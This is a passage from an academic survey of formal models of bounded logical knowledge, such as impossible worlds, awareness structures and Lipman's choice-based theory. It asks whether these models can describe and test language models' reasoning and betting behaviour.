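The worlds in Rantala's urn models obey all the laws of "and", "or", "not" and "if", so the agent is still omniscient about propositional logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof-writing task used only propositional logic, and GPT-5.2 failed to prove nearly half of the goals, which counts heavily against urn models as a description of language models. Jago also doubts that the number of draws measures ability. A mathematician who proves a theorem that takes four draws to check would have to count as able to follow four draws, and would then also count as knowing unrelated three-draw consequences that nobody has proved.

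### Candidate worlds and a test

Halpern and Pucella propose a more general recipe. They observe that people rarely list the worlds they consider possible. People describe those worlds by some condition, and the description may let in worlds that are impossible. An *implicit structure* (S, T, C) makes this precise. S is a set of candidate worlds, C gives the sentences that are true in each candidate, and T is a test that the agent applies to them:

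W = {w ∈ S : C(w) is consistent}

W′ = {w ∈ S : T(w) = true}

The impossible worlds in the resulting model are the inconsistent candidates that pass the test.

Suppose an agent wants to know which of k large numbers are prime and has not worked out the answer for any of them. S contains 2ᵏ worlds, one for each combination of answers. Only one of these worlds is possible. "Consistent" has to cover arithmetic here, because propositional logic does not determine which numbers are prime. The agent may realise that all but one of the worlds are impossible, but it cannot tell which one is possible, so T passes them all.

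With three numbers there are eight worlds. If the agent works out that one number is prime and another is not, it can tighten T to reject the worlds that disagree, which leaves two. In general, settling m of the k numbers leaves 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ worlds. A test that takes little compute might recognise that 3 is prime but fail to recognise that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1, which has more than seven million digits, is also prime. The test therefore plays the same role as the budget in algorithmic knowledge.

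The choice of S restricts the agent even if the observer can pick any T. Each candidate gives every number exactly one answer and obeys propositional logic, so the agent can be ignorant only about arithmetic. If it knows that one number is prime and knows that another is prime, it also knows that both are. An agent that reliably acted on each fact separately but never on the two together would refute this choice of S.

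Other choices of S allow open contradictions. Halpern and Pucella describe a user of a permissions database in which one rule allows women who are students to play sports and another forbids women on the faculty from playing. The user imagines a world for every combination of conditions and adds whatever follows from the rules. In a world where a woman is both a student and a faculty member, the rules both allow and forbid her to play, but a user who never looks closely at that combination will not notice. An experimenter could build S this way from the rules in a prompt, before observing any choices.

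### Bjerring's dilemma

People and language models overlook deep contradictions more often than shallow ones, but Bjerring argues in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that a model cannot capture this by excluding obviously impossible worlds and keeping those whose contradictions are well hidden. Once the obviously inconsistent worlds are excluded, small steps of reasoning bring back omniscience. If the model instead counts any set of sentences as a world, the agent need not draw even the simplest conclusion, and the model constrains nothing.

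Omniscience returns if every world an agent considers possible contains whatever follows in one easy step from the sentences already there. Suppose the agent knows p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃", and so on up to "if p₉₉₉ then p₁₀₀₀". Each world contains p₁ and "if p₁ then p₂", so it contains p₂. Since it also contains "if p₂ then p₃", it contains p₃. After 999 such steps it contains p₁₀₀₀, so the agent knows p₁₀₀₀. The same argument works for any proof whose steps are all easy, however long it is. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, add that the argument does not depend on worlds, because an agent that believes the premises and every easy consequence of its beliefs also believes p₁₀₀₀.

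Bjerring proves that a complete world, which contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A, cannot leave out easy consequences without containing an obvious contradiction. If a complete world contains all the premises and "not p₁₀₀₀", then somewhere along the chain it contains some pₙ but not pₙ₊₁. Because it is complete, it contains "not pₙ₊₁". It also contains "if pₙ then pₙ₊₁", so one inference exposes a contradiction.

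The general proof uses sentences built from "not" and "if". If a complete world has no contradiction that can be reached in at most one step, it contains exactly one of A and "not A" for every A, and it contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B. We can call an atomic sentence true if the world contains it and false otherwise. The two conditions then ensure that every longer sentence in the world is also true under this assignment, so the world is consistent. Every inconsistent complete world therefore contains a contradiction at most one step away, and a test that rejects all worlds with such a contradiction leaves no impossible worlds.

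Requiring impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic does not avoid logical omniscience. Some models use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. Bjerring and Skipper object that the agent then becomes omniscient about that logic instead of classical logic. They also point out that such a model misdescribes a program that searches for classical proofs and runs out of time.

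Bjerring's proof does not rule out incomplete worlds. For example, a world could contain the premises and "not p₁₀₀₀" but nothing else about the sentences in between. Deriving a contradiction from it would take nearly a thousand steps. But this world does not contain p₂, so an agent that considers it possible has missed the first and easiest inference in the chain.

### Can it be vague which step the agent misses?

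Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, accepts that ordinary agents miss some easy consequences, and calls these cases epistemic oversights. He answers the dilemma by arguing that nobody can rationally assert which consequence an agent has missed, although a guess might be true. A party guest who takes three sweets is not greedy and one who takes a thousand is, but nobody can know the smallest number that makes a guest greedy. Similarly, the agent's knowledge ends somewhere between p₁ and p₁₀₀₀, but nobody can rationally say at which link.

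Jago ranks worlds by the size of the smallest proof that they are inconsistent. A world that makes a sentence both true and false has rank 1, and a consistent world has infinite rank. A world with a higher rank more plausibly counts as a possibility for the agent, but the cut-off is vague. To represent vague knowledge, Jago gives the agent several versions of W′. For any sentence A that no world in the original W′ makes false, one version drops the impossible worlds in which A is not true. A claim about the agent is determinate only if it holds in every version.

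Suppose the agent knows the premises of the chain in every version, and its original W′ includes the incomplete world without p₂. In that version the agent does not know p₂. No world in W′ makes p₂ false, because such a world would be too obviously contradictory. So another version drops every impossible world without p₂, and in that version the agent knows p₂. It is therefore indeterminate whether the agent fails to know p₂. Jago proves that any failure to know a trivial consequence of what an agent determinately knows is indeterminate in the same way.

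This resolves the paradox but gives an observer nothing to test. Suppose a language model has p₁ and "if p₁ then p₂" in its prompt, and turns down a generous bet on p₂ in a hundred fresh conversations. On Jago's account it is still indeterminate whether the model knew p₂, even though the refusals look like a determinate oversight. The account does not connect indeterminate knowledge with any particular choice, so accepting the bet would have fitted it equally well. If we added the assumption that agents accept such bets less often as the proofs get longer, the prediction would come from that assumption rather than from the account. Jago presents the ranking as a standard of rationality, not as a measure of what people find obvious.

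### What the agent can reach in n steps

Bjerring and Skipper reply to Jago by describing an agent that believes only the premises of the chain and can apply "from p and 'if p then q', infer q" just once. The agent can easily draw only one consequence, p₂, and has not yet drawn it, so it is not vague which one it is missing. Yet if someone asks whether p₂ is true, the agent can immediately answer "yes", because the question prompts it to make the inference.

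Their solution separates what an agent believes from what it can infer. They allow impossible worlds to contain any inconsistent or incomplete set of sentences, and represent competence as an ability to move from one set of worlds to another. The observer fixes a set of inference rules R and a number of steps n. An n-expansion of an impossible world keeps all its sentences and may add others that R can derive from them in at most n steps. The agent can reach φ in n steps if each world it considers possible has an n-expansion in which φ is true.

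The main theorem says that steps add up. If q follows from p₁, …, pₖ in n steps, and the agent can reach each pᵢ in mᵢ steps, then it can reach q in

m₁ + … + mₖ + n

steps. For example, if it can reach p in one step and "if p then q" in two, it can reach q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. This is why the chain no longer produces omniscience. An agent that is one step from p₂ is two steps from p₃, and p₁₀₀₀ remains 999 steps away.

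An agent's choices could refute this model if the observer fixes R and n in advance. Bjerring and Skipper leave both open so that the framework can describe many kinds of agent. With the single rule above and n = 3, the agent can reach p₂, p₃ and p₄ from the original premises, but not p₅. If the prompt also states p₄ as a hint, the agent can reach p₇. An agent that knew p₅ without the hint, or gained nothing from the hint, would contradict the model.

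An agent can reach φ in n steps if some sequence of n steps leads there, so the prediction also depends on the agent not wasting steps. Bjerring and Skipper assume that a competent agent who is asked a question will reach the answer if it is close enough. With that assumption, their agent behaves in this example exactly like a rule-based knowledge algorithm limited to three steps, so these bets could refute both models but could not help us choose between them.

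A fixed n also implies a sudden drop from success to failure, which is unlikely in a language model that sometimes makes mistakes on easy steps. GPT-5.2 made roughly nine errors per thousand lines of proof. If a model erred independently on 0.9% of steps, it would reach p₄ in about 97% of runs and p₁₀₁ in about 40%, with success falling smoothly in between. As with Jago's greedy guest, an observer could not say exactly where the model's competence ends, but this would be because its errors are random, not because "knows" is vague. An experimenter could measure the decline in success by offering bets at many points along the chain.

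## Do the three models predict different behaviour?

Knowledge algorithms and impossible worlds predict the same bets for an agent that can take only three steps of reasoning. More generally, if an observer records only which sentences an agent accepts, knowledge algorithms, awareness sets and impossible worlds can each reproduce any such data, so the observer cannot use the data to choose between them. The models make different predictions only when the observer adds an assumption about the agent's worlds or also records its betting prices.

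### One list of answers, three structures

Suppose an experimenter tells a language model in a prompt that a parcel left on Monday, and that if it left on Monday, it arrives by Thursday. The experimenter then offers the model bets on four sentences and records a "yes" for each sentence the model treats as known.

| Sentence | Model's answer | Answer stored in the algorithm | In the awareness set | True in impossible world v |
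|---|---|---|---|---|
| It left on Monday | yes | "yes" | yes | yes |
| If it left on Monday, it arrives by Thursday | yes | "yes" | yes | yes |
| It arrives by Thursday | no | "no" | no | no |
| It does not arrive by Thursday | yes | "yes" | yes | yes |

This model has missed a consequence and accepted its negation, so the three sentences it accepts cannot all be true. Each formalism can still describe it. The knowledge algorithm is a lookup table, and in the impossible-worlds structure v is the only world the agent considers possible.

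The awareness structure needs the trick of letting the agent consider no state possible, so that the awareness set alone determines what it knows.

The general theorem, which Halpern and Pucella credit to earlier work, covers any finite list F of sentences and any consistent description G of the actual world. Each of the three formalisms has a structure in which G is true and the agent knows exactly the sentences in F. F and G can be chosen separately, so whether the parcel really arrives by Thursday doesn't affect the fit.

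For awareness sets and impossible worlds, F can even be infinite. A knowledge algorithm can match an infinite F only if some program can decide which sentences are in F. Language models always meet this condition, since their answers come from a program.

Halpern and Pucella also show that the only formulas valid in all structures of each formalism are those that propositional logic guarantees when "the agent knows φ" is treated as an unanalysed sentence. The unrestricted models therefore impose no laws about knowledge that a list of answers could break. This also holds for answers to several prompts, because an observer can repeat the construction for each prompt. A reversal between two equivalent prompts refutes the partition model but is consistent with all three replacements.

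Some of the formalisms also translate directly into each other. *A General Possible Worlds Framework for Reasoning about Knowledge and Belief* (Wansing, 1990) turns an awareness set into one additional impossible world, where exactly the sentences in the set are true. The agent then knows φ when φ is true in that world and in all the ordinary states the agent considers possible, which is the definition of explicit knowledge.

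The reverse translation keeps only the consistent worlds and puts in the awareness set whatever the agent knew in the original structure. Wansing notes that this often works, but not always. But Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) state in *Reasoning About Knowledge* that every impossible-worlds structure has an equivalent awareness structure. They probably disagree because Wansing's definition of an awareness structure requires the agent to consider at least one state possible, and the definition used by Fagin and colleagues does not.

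### When at least one world must be consistent

It is strange to describe anything that acts as considering no state possible, so suppose the agent must consider at least one consistent world possible. Everything it knows is true in that world, so its knowledge cannot contain a contradiction, even across several sentences. With this requirement, awareness structures and impossible-worlds structures both rule out the answers in the parcel table.

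Both the awareness model and the impossible-worlds model allow a missed consequence. If the language model had answered "no" to the fourth sentence, the awareness structure could contain a single ordinary state in which the parcel leaves on Monday and arrives by Thursday, with "it arrives by Thursday" missing from the awareness set. The impossible-worlds structure could contain that same state and a world in which only the two premises are true. Halpern and Pucella prove that any consistent list of sentences fits both models if the sentences do not themselves mention knowledge, so missed deductions alone cannot distinguish the two.

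An agent cannot miss a consequence like this one if its awareness set is built from a vocabulary. Fagin and colleagues show that a weaker restriction is enough, in which the agent is aware of every part of each sentence it is aware of. But they think this restriction is wrong if awareness means being able to compute an answer, because a program can determine that "φ or not φ" is true without working out whether φ is true.

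The consistent-world requirement does not apply to algorithmic knowledge, which is defined only by the algorithm's answer to a sentence. If the agent considers at least one state possible, only an unsound algorithm can answer "yes" to all three contradictory sentences in the table. Contradictory answers are therefore evidence against soundness, but not against the rest of the algorithmic model.

Whether to require a consistent world depends on which mistakes an observer wants to allow. An agent that misses a deduction fails to rule something out, so if its information is true, it still considers the actual world possible. But an invalid inference can make an agent rule out too much. When GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15", it excluded the worlds where only A16 is true, and one of those might have been the actual world. The requirement may therefore be false for a model that makes such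 errors.

A smaller difference is whether an agent that knows that it knows φ must also know φ. In an impossible-worlds structure with at least one consistent world, it must, because "the agent knows φ" is true in the consistent world and has its ordinary meaning there, so φ is true in every world the agent considers possible. In an awareness structure, an agent can know that it knows φ without knowing φ. This can happen when its awareness set contains "the agent knows φ" but not φ, while the awareness sets in the states it considers possible do contain φ.

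If a language model bet on "I know φ" but refused to bet on φ, this would probably count against both formalisms, so it wouldn't help an experimenter choose between them. The formalisms differ on this pattern only if the agent's awareness set varies across the states it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Fagin and colleagues point out that the set does not vary in this way when awareness depends only on the agent's local state. That is a natural assumption about a language model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt.

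### What happens to probabilities

Betting prices contain more information than yes-or-no answers. Suppose each world the agent considers possible has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of φ, written ℓ(φ), is the total weight of the worlds where φ is true. An agent that cares only about expected money will pay up to ℓ(φ) dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true.

This stops awareness structures from fitting contradictory answers by having the agent consider no state possible, because such an agent has nothing to assign weights to. Impossible-worlds structures can still fit those answers by giving v a weight of 1.

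Halpern and Pucella prove that all the usual laws of probability hold in awareness structures, including:

- ℓ(φ) = 1 if φ is a logical truth
- ℓ(¬φ) = 1 − ℓ(φ)
- ℓ(φ ∧ ψ) + ℓ(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = ℓ(φ)

Every state in an awareness structure is consistent. Exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true in each state, so their probabilities add up to 1. Equivalent sentences are true in the same states, so they have the same probability. The awareness set does not affect these probabilities.

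In the example of the box with the digit of √2, an awareness structure assigns probability 1 to "the box contains $200", even if the sentence is missing from the awareness set. Oddly, an agent that bets according to ℓ would therefore pay up to $200 for the box without explicitly knowing what it contains.

Cozic presents this as a dilemma for awareness models of choice. An observer can apply an ordinary decision rule to the states the agent considers possible, but then the awareness set doesn't affect the agent's choices. Otherwise the observer needs a new rule that depends on which sentences are in the set. The eavesdropper in the acrostic example followed a simple rule of this kind, naming the secret word only when it explicitly knew the word. That rule works for a bet the agent takes or leaves, but it doesn't determine what price the agent would pay when it is unsure.

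In impossible-worlds structures, the laws of probability fail. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only remaining restriction on probabilities, considered apart from the agent's knowledge, is that each lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent considers two worlds possible:

| World | Weight | φ | not φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (consistent) | 0.7 | true | not true |
| v (impossible) | 0.3 | true | true |
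| **Probability** | | **1.0** | **0.3** |

The weights add up to 1, but the probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to 1.3. The agent would therefore pay $1.30 in total for two tickets, one on each sentence, that each pay $1 if their sentence is true. The actual world is consistent, so exactly one ticket pays and the agent loses 30 cents. The agent considers the price fair because both tickets pay in v, so their expected payout is 0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $2 = $1.30. If neither sentence were true in v, the agent would value the pair at 70 cents, sell both tickets at that price, and have to pay out $1.

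Cozic gives an example in which an agent considers p more likely than "p or q". Four ordinary states, one for each combination of truth values of p and q, have weight 1/8 each. An impossible state with weight 1/2 makes p true and "p or q" false. So p has probability 3/4, and "p or q" only 3/8. If the agent then learns that p implies "p or q", it drops the impossible state and rescales the other weights. The probability of p becomes 1/2 and that of "p or q" becomes 3/4, which is the order logic requires.

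### What incoherent prices count against

These theorems imply that an agent whose prices break the laws of probability cannot be an awareness agent that bets according to ℓ. Bruno de Finetti proved that prices for a finite collection of events are consistent with some probability distribution exactly when nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against them. An experimenter can therefore test the awareness model by checking whether such a profit is possible, without knowing how any of the events turned out.

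Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did this search by computer. They asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, and put each of the 14 questions in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. This profit averaged 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents.

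These prices refute an awareness model of all 15 language models only if they express the language models' own probabilities, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Andrews and Sarkar warn that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its "true" beliefs. They scored each run separately, so random variation between answers tends to increase the measured profit. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the profit tenfold.

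Cozic points out another assumption, that the agent applies its decision rule perfectly even when it reasons poorly about everything else. A language model with coherent probabilities could still state incoherent prices if it miscalculated them.

A defender of awareness models could read ℓ as the objective probability of a sentence, not the agent's opinion. Halpern and Pucella agree that equivalent sentences should then have equal probabilities, whether or not the agent notices the equivalence. On this reading, the model no longer predicts the agent's prices, so those prices can't refute it.

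Awareness structures also rule out the defence that the agent bets on what it explicitly knows about its probabilities, which might be wrong. Halpern and Pucella show that everything an agent in these structures explicitly knows about ℓ is true, so it can't know both that φ has probability 1.0 and that "not φ" has probability 0.3. An unsound knowledge algorithm can answer "yes" to both statements, as it can to any other contradiction.

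The agent might also have no probability for some sentences. In *Probabilistic Unawareness* (2016), someone choosing a holiday house has thought about how far it is from the sea and from a bar, but never about whether there is an airport nearby, and so has no degree of belief about the airport. An awareness model of this kind can explain a missing price, but not prices of $1.00 and $0.30 for φ and "not φ", because the states the person considers still settle every question the person has thought of.

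### Why impossible worlds fit any prices

Unrestricted impossible worlds have the opposite weakness. Suppose an agent pays 90 cents for a ticket on "n is prime", 60 cents for one on "n is not prime", and only 40 cents for one on "n is prime or n is not prime". Halpern and Pucella's proof contains a recipe for fitting prices like these. It sorts the sentences by price and gives each gap between neighbouring prices to a separate world:

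| Impossible world | Weight | "Prime or not prime" | "Not prime" | "Prime" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.4 | true | true | true |
| v₂ | 0.2 | not true | true | true |
| v₃ | 0.3 | not true | not true | true |
| v₄ | 0.1 | not true | not true | not true |
| **Price** | | **$0.40** | **$0.60** | **$0.90** |

The same recipe works for any finite list of prices between $0 and $1, so no such list could count against the model. Requiring the model to include a consistent world does not change this, because the observer can give that world a weight of zero. Recording yes-or-no answers alongside the prices adds one constraint. If the agent knows a sentence, that sentence is true in every world the agent considers possible, so its ticket must be worth the full $1. Cozic concedes that impossible states provide a framework for describing limited reasoners, not a theory of how they reason.

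Prices can still give a lower bound on the weight of the impossible worlds. A consistent world adds its own weight to ℓ(φ) + ℓ(¬φ), because exactly one of the two sentences is true in it. An impossible world adds between zero and twice its weight. If the sum is 1.3, the impossible worlds must have a total weight of at least 0.3. Andrews and Sarkar's profit per dollar gives a similar bound, because impossible worlds can move each price at most their total weight away from a coherent price. Leaving noise aside, explaining Mistral Small 3.2's prices would require impossible worlds with an average weight of at least 20%. An observer who had set a limit of 10% in advance could reject the impossible-worlds model.

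Restrictions on what happens inside the impossible worlds also make predictions. Suppose that "or" behaves normally in all of them, so that "φ or ψ" is true exactly when at least one of its parts is. Cozic shows that "φ or ψ" then cannot cost more than φ and ψ together. If "and" behaves normally too, the prices obey

ℓ(φ ∨ ψ) = ℓ(φ) + ℓ(ψ) − ℓ(φ ∧ ψ)

Under both restrictions, the agent that pays $1.00 for φ and $0.30 for "not φ" must also pay $0.30 for a ticket on "φ and not φ". Refusing to pay anything for that ticket would refute the restricted model.

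One especially incoherent set of answers in Andrews and Sarkar's study breaks the rule for "or". The language model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock would fall by up to one standard deviation, and 0.3833 that it would be unchanged or rise by less than that. It gave the combined range a probability of 0.8167, but the two separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833. If the language model interpreted the combined range as "one or the other", no set of impossible worlds in which "or" works normally can produce these probabilities. To explain them with impossible worlds, an observer would have to give at least 3.3% of the weight to worlds where the return is in the combined range but in neither of its two parts.

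## Can impossible worlds be recovered from choices?

An observer who picks the impossible worlds freely can fit any list of prices, so the observer needs a basis other than convenience for choosing them. Lipman derives them from the agent's choices, much as Savage derived probabilities from bets. The observer starts with only consistent states, watches how the agent's choices change with its information, and adds the impossible worlds needed to explain the changes.

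Including the impossible worlds from the outset would be simpler, but it would require too much of the agent. Covering every possibility for the first 10,000 digits of √2 would take at least 100,000 states, and an agent with limited reasoning would have to rank all the ways of assigning payoffs to them. It would also need sensible preferences after learning contradictory information, such as that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B $10 more than C, and C $10 more than A. In Lipman's theory, the agent ranks only acts defined on consistent states and receives only consistent information.

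### What the agent gains from a sentence

The data consist of one preference ranking, ≽_I, for each consistent information set I. The agent acts on this ranking after whatever thinking it does about I, and the theory assumes nothing about how that thinking works.

The agent recognises that two information sets I and J are logically equivalent, written I ≈ J, if both fit the same consistent states and it has the same preferences after both:

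I ≈ J when S(I) = S(J) and ≽_I = ≽_J

An agent that takes the sure $190 in the square-root example, but takes the box once someone adds that f(1) = 200, has failed to recognise an equivalence. People also miss equivalences in much easier material. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, discuss an experiment by McNeil and colleagues on treatments for lung cancer. In it, 18% of participants preferred radiation to surgery when the statistics gave the number of patients who survived, and 44% did when the statistics gave the equivalent number who died.

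*Framing Matters* (2026) argues that researchers studying language models tend to confuse this kind of rewording with persuasion or with changes in the facts. That confusion would invalidate an inference from choices to impossible worlds, because a model that chooses differently after the facts change may be reasoning perfectly.

From recognised equivalence Lipman builds an ordering of information sets, "more informative than":

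I ≥* J when I ≈ I ∪ J or I ≈ J

Sentence I ranks at least as high as sentence J if adding J to I does not change the agent's choices, or if the agent recognises the two as equivalent. For example, suppose an agent has heard "it is snowing", and its choices do not change when it also hears "it is snowing or raining". The agent then ranks the first sentence at least as high as the second.

### When a set of worlds exists

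Let S* be a set of worlds that includes all the consistent states and perhaps some impossible ones, and let S*(I) be the worlds in S* where every sentence in I is true. S* *preserves* the agent's recognised equivalences if S*(I) = S*(J) exactly when the agent recognises I and J as equivalent (I ≈ J).

Lipman's Theorem 1 connects such worlds to the ordering. S* preserves the recognised equivalences if and only if, for all I and J,

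I ≥* J ⟺ S*(I) ⊆ S*(J)

More informative sets leave fewer worlds open, as they should.

Not every agent has a suitable S*. By Theorem 2, one exists if and only if the agent's preferences are *consistent*, which requires two things of the ordering:

- **Transitivity:** if I ≥* J and J ≥* K, then I ≥* K.
- **Agreement with single sentences:** I ≥* J exactly when I ≥* {φ} for every sentence φ in J.

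Both conditions are necessary. By Theorem 1, the ordering mirrors the subset relation, which is transitive. The worlds where all of J is true are the intersection of the sets of worlds where each sentence in J is true, so S*(I) is a subset of S*(J) exactly when it is a subset of S*({φ}) for each φ in J.

To show that the two conditions are also sufficient, Lipman constructs the worlds. For each information set I, he pools the sentences of all the information sets that the agent recognises as equivalent to I into a set π(I). If the preferences are consistent, π(I) contains exactly the sentences from which the agent would learn nothing new after learning I. Each π(I) defines a world in which only those sentences are true. The consistent states are among these worlds, because no sentence can be added to a consistent state without contradiction.

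The second condition is stronger than it looks, because it rules out an agent that gains nothing from φ or ψ alone but gains something from the two together. Lipman admits that such a case is quite plausible. For example, a language model might make no use of either of two lemmas alone and derive the theorem only when it has both.

Worlds alone do not explain choices, so Theorem 3 adds probabilities and payoffs. The representation consists of a probability μ on S*, a utility function u, and a function h that extends each act f from the consistent states to the impossible worlds. After I, the agent ranks acts by

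E[u(h(f)(w)) | w ∈ S*(I)]

h does not change the act in consistent states. Every information set after which the agent cares about anything must also contain a consistent state with positive probability. Without this requirement, the observer could put all the probability on impossible worlds, and the theory would rule out almost nothing that Theorem 2 doesn't already.

An agent has such a representation only if its preferences are consistent and some utility function can express each ranking ≽_I. These conditions are also sufficient if the language contains at least one contradictory sentence. If it contains none, they are sufficient when two further conditions hold. The first is that the agent cares only about the payoff in the true state whenever it recognises that its information settles the state. The second is that a single unbounded utility scale describes how it ranks those payoffs.

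A utility function can represent a ranking only if the preferences are transitive. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and found that their preferences were generally transitive, with violations only in the chat versions. That result concerns preferences among options after one prompt, whereas the transitivity in Theorem 2 concerns comparisons between prompts. A model could easily satisfy the first without satisfying the second.

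### Two agents that can take one step

Lipman remarks that transitivity excludes resource-bounded reasoning. Suppose an agent has time to deduce J from I, or K from J, but not both. We would then expect I ≥* J and J ≥* K but not I ≥* K. A worked example, which is not Lipman's, shows that transitivity fails for some agents with a budget but not all. If it failed for all of them, the theory would be of little use for language models.

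Ada, Ben and Cleo may come to dinner. If Ada comes, Ben comes, and if Ben comes, Cleo comes. Let a, b and c be the sentences "Ada is coming", "Ben is coming" and "Cleo is coming", so the rules are a → b and b → c. An agent hears some of the three sentences, which form its information set, thinks briefly, and orders a meal for each guest it concludes is coming. Two information sets give the agent the same preferences exactly when they lead it to the same list of guests.

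The *parallel* agent applies both rules once, at the same time, to what it has been told. The *one-step* agent applies a single rule, to the earliest premise it has, even if someone has already told it the result. The eight possible information sets lead to these conclusions:

| Told | Parallel agent concludes | Parallel agent would gain nothing from | One-step agent concludes, and would gain nothing from |
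|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| a | a, b | a | a, b |
| b | b, c | b, c | b, c |
| c | c | c | c |
| a, b | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b |
| a, c | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| b, c | b, c | b, c | b, c |
| a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c |

The third column follows from the second. After hearing a alone, the parallel agent concludes that Ada and Ben are coming. If it also hears b, it can apply the second rule and conclude that Cleo is coming, so it learns something from b even though it could have worked b out.

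An information set ranks above another when every sentence of the second appears in the first one's "gain nothing" entry. For the parallel agent this ordering is transitive. The set {b} ranks above {c} and {b, c}, and everything those two sets rank above is also in the entry for {b}. The sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c} rank above every set. Each of {a}, {c} and {b, c} ranks above only its own subsets. Agreement with single sentences also holds, because the entries are lists of sentences. The parallel agent is therefore consistent, despite its tiny budget.

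The one-step agent treats {a} like {a, b}, because in both cases it spends its step on Ada and never gets to Cleo, so {a} ≥* {b}. It also treats {b} like {b, c}, so {b} ≥* {c}. But it doesn't treat {a} like {a, c}, because after {a} it orders no meal for Cleo. This means {a} ≥* {c} is false and transitivity fails. By Theorem 2, no set of worlds can then preserve what this agent recognises.

(The theory also needs the denials of the three sentences, or there would be no state in which a guest stays away. If the agents draw no conclusions from denials, the twelve further information sets that contain one leave both results as they are.)

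Lipman's remark is thus correct for the one-step agent but not for the parallel one. In the informal argument, I is more informative than J because the agent can deduce J from I. Under the definition, I is more informative only if *hearing* J would change nothing, and an agent short of time can benefit from a hint even when it repeats something the agent would have worked out.

The one-step agent has no representation, although its ordering matches its knowledge exactly. The parallel agent has a representation, but the worlds in it misdescribe the agent. Since {a} does not rank above {b}, Theorem 1 requires a world where Ada comes and Ben does not. That world must have positive probability, or the agent would make the same choices after {a} as after {a, b}. Yet the agent has just ordered Ben's meal. The representation still holds only because h may let the meal pay off in a world where "Ben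 is coming" is not true.

### The same choices, different worlds

The ordering comes straight from choices, so an observer with complete data can identify it. The worlds are another matter. Lipman states that the extended state set is not unique, and Theorem 6, in an appendix, characterises all the alternatives. Leaving aside contradictory sentences, which the observer may include or omit at will, a set of worlds that contains the consistent states preserves the agent's recognised equivalences if and only if

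- any world that contains an information set I also contains all of π(I), and
- each π(I) consists of the sentences that some group of worlds has in common.

The second condition gives the observer a lot of freedom, because different groups of worlds can have the same sentences in common. A small invented agent shows how much. Its language has three sentences, "p", "not p" and "p or not p", and it recognises no logical equivalences at all. Each act pays x dollars if p is true and y dollars if it isn't. The agent ranks acts as follows:

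| Told | Ranks acts by |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3x + 2y |
| "p or not p" | x + y |
| "p" | 9x + y |
| "p" and "p or not p" | x |
| "not p" | 2x + 3y |
| "not p" and "p or not p" | y |

One explanation adds a single impossible world to the two consistent states. In the impossible world, "p" and "not p" are both true but "p or not p" is not, and every act yields 0.8x + 0.2y. All three worlds are equally likely. After hearing "p", the agent keeps one consistent state and the impossible world, so it ranks acts by x + 0.8x + 0.2y, or equivalently by 9x + y. The explanation also fits the other rows.

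A second explanation adds two impossible worlds instead. In the first, only "p" is true, and acts pay 0.8x + 0.2y. In the second, only "not p" is true, and acts pay 0.6x + 0.4y. The second impossible world has probability 2/5, and the first impossible world and the two consistent states have probability 1/5 each. After "not p", the agent ranks acts by 0.2y + 0.4(0.6x + 0.4y) = 0.24x + 0.36y. This again matches the table, and the explanation fits the remaining rows too.

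The first assigns a probability of one third to an open contradiction, while the second assigns no probability to contradictions but three fifths to worlds with gaps. An observer cannot tell from the choices in the table which is right, or how much weight the impossible worlds carry.

Part of the problem is that h is unrestricted, as Lipman points out. Requiring a sure ten dollars to pay ten dollars in every world does not help, because both explanations satisfy that requirement. A stronger rule would require an act to pay x in every world where "p" is true and "not p" is not. This rules out the second explanation, whose first impossible world violates the rule, but not the first, whose only world meeting that condition is the consistent state. However, the observer would have to justify the rule on other grounds, and the parallel agent violated a similar one when it let Ben's meal pay off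 without Ben.

Impossible worlds in a representation of an agent's choices are not reliable evidence that the agent reasons badly. Theorem 5 describes an agent that recognises every logical equivalence, in a language with a sentence for every event. Representing its choices may still require worlds beyond the consistent states. These either contain only what several consistent states have in common or make every sentence true. Lipman observes that these extra worlds can accommodate violations of Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that an agent that prefers f to g if an event happens, and also if it doesn't, should prefer f. Representing a flawless reasoner with an unusual attitude to uncertainty can therefore require extra worlds, just as representing a poor reasoner can. The two can be told apart by which logical equivalences they recognise.

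### Simple implication

Assumptions about the agent's reasoning can narrow the choice of worlds. Lipman's main example is *simple implication*, which requires {φ} ≥* {ψ} whenever ψ follows from φ alone. An agent that satisfies it recognizes whatever a single sentence implies but may fail to combine two premises.

Theorem 4 shows that, in a language without contradictory sentences, the agent respects simple implication if and only if every world in S* is a union of intersections of consistent states. An intersection keeps the sentences that a group of consistent states share, and a union pools several such collections. A world that contains φ therefore also contains everything that follows from φ by itself. It can still contain "p" and "if p then q" without "q", because neither premise implies "q" on its own.

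For the invented agent above, this rules out all three impossible worlds in the two explanations. Each makes "p" or "not p" true without making "p or not p" true, although it follows from either. The agent violates simple implication because its choices after being told "p" change when it is also told "p or not p".

The condition, which Lipman calls intuitive though not trivial, is far too strong for mathematical facts. A mathematical truth holds in every consistent state, so in this framework it follows from any sentence. An agent that respects simple implication and has heard "it is raining" would gain nothing from being told the 10,000th digit of √2. By transitivity, the same is true of any agent that has heard anything, so such an agent could never make the two choices in the square-root example.

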